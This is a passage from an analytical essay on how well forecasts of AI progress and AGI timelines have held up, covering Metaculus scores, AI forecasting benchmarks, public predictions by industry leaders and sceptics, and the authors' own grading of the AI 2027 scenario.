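where 1{*o* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the answer is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. This treats the forecast as a long list of yes-or-no forecasts ("at most 10?", "at most 11?") and averages their Brier scores, so lower is better.

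| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The critic's figure of 0.237 came from a small subset of the yes-or-no questions. The full figure of 0.207 is better but not impressive. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 71% or 29% would get about the same score. Metaculus replies that the questions may have been hard. It simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd that gave the same probabilities, which scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So the forecasts could have been well calibrated, but they were often not very informative.

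The crowd did better at predicting numbers and dates, with an error 44% below the no-knowledge baseline. But that baseline is easy to beat because it treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely, even when most are implausible.

Metaculus staff wrote the analysis, so they had an interest in the result, but they were open about its limits. The questions covered AI capabilities, company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warns that a good overall record on these questions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one, including the question about AGI.

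TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that the Metaculus community's median date for AGI moved from roughly 50 years away in 2020 to 2033 by early 2026, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. These figures should be treated as approximate, because the article gets the date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers wrong. Metaculus's own list of questions showed a date of October 2032 in July 2026.

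Two readings six years apart aren't enough to tell whether that was too much movement for a rational crowd. Assuming a constant yearly chance, a median 50 years away in 2020 implies about a 16% chance of AGI by 2033. A single jump from there to 50% would be about four fifths of the movement we should expect before the question is settled. Many small steps in one direction would count as less movement, and moving back and forth would count as more. We can't tell from the two readings how often the date moved later in between, so we can't tell whether the crowd overreacted to each new model.

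### AI systems as forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The comparison is uncertain because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to adjust for the newer questions.

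On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times. In a separate Metaculus contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found this gap far too small to be significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

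Critics think some of these results overstate the machines' forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that some of ForecastBench's supposedly harder questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mostly require looking up data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. Another analysis, *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market prices they were shown. A system could therefore do well by staying close to the market.

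All these tests involve short-term forecasts. The questions in a spring 2026 contest run by Metaculus (2026) resolved between January and May of that year. Nobody has tested AI systems on forecasts of ten or twenty years. Alexander describes an ideal experiment, in which researchers would build an AI with no information about modern events and ask it to predict them. Until someone runs that experiment, a system's success in the Metaculus Cup is no better evidence about the date of AGI than a superforecaster's success would be.

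### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

The organisers of the persuasion tournament hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, meaning that the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

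The result means only that relying on the participants who were most accurate on short-range questions wouldn't have led to higher or lower estimates of the danger. Nobody can yet measure how good those participants are at long-range forecasting, because nobody knows whose estimates for 2100 are right.

Chance could also have hidden a real connection between skill and estimates of risk. The institute had few resolved questions, and many participants had similar scores, so luck probably explains much of the difference between them. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If four fifths of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13, and more often than not it would fail to reach significance.

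We have some evidence about how long forecasting skill lasts, but it comes from world politics. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy fell faster over longer periods on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

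That last finding is mildly encouraging for experts, since they had a short-range advantage on AI in 2022. But a forecaster can do well on nuclear weapons by assuming that most countries without them will still lack them in ten years, while assuming similar continuity in AI has failed badly. Even with their advantage in 2022, the experts gave an average probability of only 24.6% to things that happened.

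Superforecasters' proven advantage covers a much shorter period than 20 years. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is very useful for predicting an election, but 20 years is about 24 times as long as 300 days.

Checking the panel's short-range forecasts may do little to test its date for AGI. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and expected AGI in 2050 if it came this century. Suppose AI reaches the first milestone in 2027, one year after the forecast instead of four. If the experts misjudged only that step, AGI still comes 20 years later, in 2047. If they overestimated the time for every remaining step by the same factor of four, AGI comes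 in 2032, six years after the forecast. The same short-range error is consistent with both dates, so choosing between them requires a view about how software tasks relate to the rest of human work.

Short-term results are more informative when forecasters say in advance what would change their minds. Someone who expects AGI late because they think AI will struggle with original mathematics should move their date earlier if it succeeds, but that success gives no such reason to a forecaster whose doubts are about clumsy robots. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought agree on such bets and stake their reputations on the results. Before the persuasion tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to distant dangers, because feedback is slow and good substitutes for the final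 outcome are hard to find.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

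## Public predictions by company leaders, scenario writers and sceptics

Company leaders, essayists and critics usually word their own predictions, whereas forecasting tournaments set an exact question and deadline in advance. Whoever grades these public predictions later has to decide what would have counted as success, and the verdict often depends on that decision.

### Radiologists, programmers and a bet

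AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Five had been graded by September 2026, and four of those were wrong. The four wrong predictions came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and three company leaders: Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

Hinton said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. The number of American radiologists rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. This is the main evidence against him, and it shows that his advice was bad, since hospitals still needed the people he would have discouraged. It doesn't directly test his forecast, which was about how well machines would perform, because a hospital can hire more radiologists even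 if a program reads scans better than they do. A direct test would have compared the two on a radiologist's actual work in 2021. The forecast was still probably wrong, because hospitals that are short of radiologists have every reason to use a program that could replace them.

Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This can only be tested against a list of abilities, because calculators have been better than any human at arithmetic for decades. He was wrong on any list that covers most of what people do. GPT-5, one of the best models of 2025, had only a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours.

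Amodei's forecast is harder to grade because the ledger's summary, "AI writes 90% of code" by 2025, doesn't specify whose code he meant. Observer (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, as saying in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, though he was describing a product he runs. If Cherny was right, the forecast came true at Anthropic at about the deadline, but not for programmers worldwide. Even when AI writes nearly all of a company's code, people can still decide what to build and check the result.

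Amodei later made a bolder forecast. At Davos in 2026, he said the industry was six to twelve months away from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish, which puts the deadline around January 2027. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Those tasks aren't a sample of all software engineering, but the failure rate is a reason to expect another near miss.

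The only prediction listed as a hit in the ledger is Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system did so with 35 points out of 42. But the bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought this result more likely than Christiano did. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance can sensibly bet on it against someone who gives it 10%, even though both expect it not to happen. It is therefore generous to count the bet as a successful prediction, just as it would have been unfair to count it as a failed one if no AI had won gold.

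### Sixteen out of seventeen

Sceptics' claims need the same scrutiny. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions about 2025 as correct, or 94%, which is about the accuracy that high confidence should imply.

Marcus did the grading himself, however, and some of the results he lists are vague. One is that many people would agree that scaling up models has reached diminishing returns, which is a claim about opinion. Another concerns a set of tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, chose for a bet. Marcus reports that no system had solved more than four of them, "or maybe any". If he can't say whether the count is zero or four, the bet will be hard to settle.

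Marcus also says that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, weren't reliable in 2025. *AI 2027* had predicted this, describing the agents of 2025 as impressive but "in practice unreliable". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judge their description broadly accurate. They also give themselves credit for saying that AIs would "function more like employees" that year, though Altman's similar claim, that agents would join the workforce in 2025, counts as a miss in the ledger.

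Marcus, a leading sceptic, and two forecasters who expected AGI within about six years all take credit for foreseeing that agents would be unreliable. They may all deserve it, but a prediction that both sides made is not evidence for either side's view of the following decade. The same is true of predicting that AGI won't arrive in a particular year. Even a forecaster whose median is always 20 years away should be 97% sure that it won't arrive next year. Marcus doubts that many people would publicly disagree with his forecast of no AGI in 2026 or 2027. He should get the most credit for predictions that optimists disputed at the time.

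One of those now looks wrong. Todd reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". If OpenAI's claimed proofs hold up, Schmidt was right. The remark doesn't affect Marcus's score of 16, which covers only predictions about 2025. But a fair account of his record has to include it, as Hinton's has to include his decades of support for neural networks when most of the field preferred other methods.

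Sceptics can also make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one that Jessica Taylor made in 2023 about a small word puzzle, which was to write 20 words in which certain words repeat exactly twice or three times in a row. Taylor thought that AI might solve that exact puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at a similar one that people find easy. Taylor later marked the prediction false and admitted underestimating progress, especially from models trained to reason step by step.

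Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* also gives a forecast that can be scored, unlike a dismissal such as "pure fantasy". Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood defines what would count as that prediction coming true, then gives it a chance of about 6%. The squared error of Redwood's forecast will be 0.0036 if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time and 0.88 if it does. Redwood gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticises the company for not saying what should happen along the way.

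### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an essay published more than a year before ChatGPT. It described how AI might develop in each year up to 2026. He thought most stories about the future were unreliable because writers pick an ending and arrange events to reach it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, about a year and a half earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted in his essay. AI also beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years earlier than predicted. The rise in AI-written propaganda that he predicted did not happen. Alexander had a reason to be generous, because he was introducing a new scenario that he had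 helped Kokotajlo write.

One volunteer who checked the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024 was less enthusiastic but still impressed. Of 35 predictions, the volunteer judged 19 completely right, nine partly right or unclear, and seven wrong. The share that was completely right fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024, as we would expect when a forecast reaches further ahead. These verdicts also depend on who gives them, and readers disagreed, for example, about whether the hype around AI had begun to fade in 2024, as Kokotajlo had predicted. He later assessed the essay himself for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

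The essay is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading, but much weaker evidence about his date for AGI, because none of those 35 predictions required machines to match people at most work.

### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many more numbers, and Lifland and Kokotajlo used them to estimate how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. If a quantity reaches some level after six months in the scenario but takes a year in reality, the pace is 50%. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%.

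| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Most of the numbers behind the 65% required some judgement. For example, METR's time horizon at 80% success was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in an erroneous graph they had published with the scenario. The 104% figure is the right one for testing whether their model works, though 66% is right for judging what they published.

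The lowest figure was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which grew at 17% of the predicted pace. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story. Much of the year's actual progress therefore went towards reaching the level the scenario had started from.

The overall score also depended on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Treating every prediction equally gave a higher mean of 75% and median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* favours the less flattering category average, on the sensible grounds that computing power is less informative than what AI can do with it.

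By July 2026 a preliminary analysis had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of that rise reflects faster progress. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the group had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the least accurate. It also dropped some predictions about computing power, so we can't tell from the totals how much the change of method contributed.

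In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until the end of 2027. At 75% it would happen in the summer of 2027, and at 90% in the spring. These dates assume a constant pace, but in February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to fall as companies found it harder to add computing power and staff.

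The predictions about society did worse. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, and the authors concede that this hasn't happened. Their largest error was about how much the American public would worry about AI. They wonder whether they chose the wrong survey question, since AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier. They may be right, and to their credit they kept the original measure, but forecasters can make almost any prediction look successful by choosing a new measure after seeing the result.

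### A scenario set in the most likely year

Whether a pace below 100% shows that the authors were too optimistic depends on what the scenario was meant to represent. In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview about the scenario, Eli Lifland says 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, his median had moved later, but everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would also have taken a lot of rewriting.

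The most likely year for AGI to arrive can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 50% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. This forecaster would be 80% sure that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027, so a scenario in which it arrives that year should usually prove too early.

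In April 2025 Lifland's own median forecast for an AI that could take over coding was 2030, about five years away, compared with 21 months in the scenario. For his median to be right, events would have to move at about a third of the scenario's pace on average. So far AI has moved at 70% to 90% of that pace, which is slower than the scenario but well ahead of his median. This doesn't prove that he was too cautious, because he may have expected the early steps to go quickly and the later ones much more slowly. But calling the authors too optimistic could be right about the scenario and still wrong about Lifland, who helped write it.

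A detailed story also can't describe the most likely event at every step. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening within two years. The scenario therefore includes details that its writers thought individually unlikely, such as a particular set of goals for the AI, which Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Readers can fairly grade the scenario's main trends, but a wrong detail of this kind is hardly a failure.

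### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Todd's comparison, published in October 2026, covers about 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and that experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main exception, and he thinks they were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that a reader who took their "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well.

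Todd and the ledger judge forecasts by different standards. The ledger marks Musk, Amodei and Altman as wrong because their claims did not come true by their deadlines, while Todd considers how late a claim was. A forecast that comes true two months late is therefore a miss in the ledger but a success by Todd's standard.

Whether a forecast was only "slightly" off also depends on how we measure the error. Something that takes 18 months instead of six is only a year late, but it has taken three times as long as predicted. Todd's own worst benchmark forecast was off by a similar factor in the other direction. He allowed at least 53 months for a FrontierMath score that AI had almost reached after 13. The leaders' errors look small partly because they were predicting only months ahead. If the same factor applied to a claim that AGI is two years away, AGI would arrive in two to six years, but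 nobody knows whether it applies to such claims.

The choice of questions also favours Todd's conclusion. Most of his examples are benchmarks, company revenue and mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest. He acknowledges the exceptions, such as GDP and employment. But even on benchmarks, "almost everyone" is too strong, because the median forecasts in the survey Epoch AI analysed were mostly close to the results.

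The short period is a bigger problem, because fast progress throughout those 18 months favoured the most aggressive forecasts. Someone who had run the same comparison in 1967, ten years after Simon and Newell's predictions about chess, would have concluded that the optimists were hopeless at forecasting. Todd's results are a good reason to stop assuming that company leaders exaggerate everything by years, but we can't infer from them whether progress will slow down or who will be right if it does.

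### Who collects the claims, and who grades them

The ledger's success rate so far is one in five, but a website that collects the most attention-grabbing predictions will include many that are badly wrong. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a more complete record, because the annual report grades every forecast it makes. Since 2018 it has counted 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%. The two lists contain different kinds of claims, so selection may not explain the whole gap, but one in five is not a good estimate of the normal accuracy of AI forecasts.

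The report has sometimes graded its own forecasts generously. One forecast was that small models would match the best score on an image-recognition test with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The report counts this as a hit, although the model it cites had about a fifth of the parameters and scored 89.53%, short of the 90.88% it needed to match. It also counts as a hit a forecast that an AI-generated song would reach one of two top-hits lists, partly because a song reached number 27 in Germany. The latest grading looks stricter, with only two of last year's ten forecasts counted as hits, compared with 31 of the 59 before them.

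Nathan Benaich, who writes *The State of AI Report 2026*, invests in AI companies and benefits if people expect rapid progress. The report names several of these companies, including the self-driving company Wayve (Benaich, 2026). Other graders have interests too. Marcus has built a reputation on doubting the industry. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, which looks more reasonable if most people expected slower progress than occurred. These interests are a reason to prefer gradings that others can check, though they don't make the verdicts wrong.

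*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's main claims on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong claim was that freely available models would become less important. The author also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers who disagree can argue about the evidence without guessing the standard.

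### "AGI 2027."

The last of the State of AI Report's nine forecasts for the coming year is just "AGI 2027," with no definition. Lee (2026), in the Korean essay *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 Prediction Be Graded?"), compares it with the other eight, which at least describe events, such as an American state passing a particular law or a card network introducing a rule for purchases by AI agents. Lee also praises one of last year's misses, a forecast that AI agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales. People did begin shopping through agents, but the stated threshold made it possible to admit that sales had fallen short.

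Lee defends "AGI 2027" by suggesting that it may be more a slogan for the report's tenth anniversary than a serious measurement. He also argues that the choice of definition partly decides the answer, since a loose one may already have been met and a strict one may take decades. That is true, but it is a reason to choose a definition before the result is known. The report's evidence that AI is advancing quickly doesn't make up for the missing definition. Benaich himself notes that AI's abilities remain uneven and that nobody has shown that AI can keep improving AI without human help.

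Marcus has predicted that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. By the end of 2027, both he and Benaich could say they were right, even though their predictions appear to contradict each other.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Some researchers think human-level AI already exists, including the 22% of respondents who said so in the Cybernews poll. A person can reasonably believe that current models meet the poll's definition, because it covers "a wide range" of intellectual tasks, not all or even most of them.

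The AI Futures Project uses the term for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Kokotajlo and Lifland both place its arrival in the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is also demanding, and its panel's median date is still decades away. Both groups may agree with the 22% about what current systems can do. The same machine could meet the Cybernews definition and fall well short of the other two.

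Anyone who says an AGI forecast came true therefore has to say which definition the forecaster used. If Marcus had accepted the Cybernews definition, about a fifth of the researchers in that poll would say he was already wrong. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, his prediction still stands. A grader who chooses between these definitions now is deciding whether Marcus was right.

The problem also affects predictions about things other than AGI. The ledger lists a prediction that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029 as "on track", but it has already come true if a five-minute test like Jones and Bergen's counts.

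Graders should use the forecaster's own definition, even if they now think it was a poor one. If the forecaster didn't give one, the forecast can't be scored. If Benaich grades "AGI 2027" anyway, he will have to choose a definition after seeing the systems it applies to.
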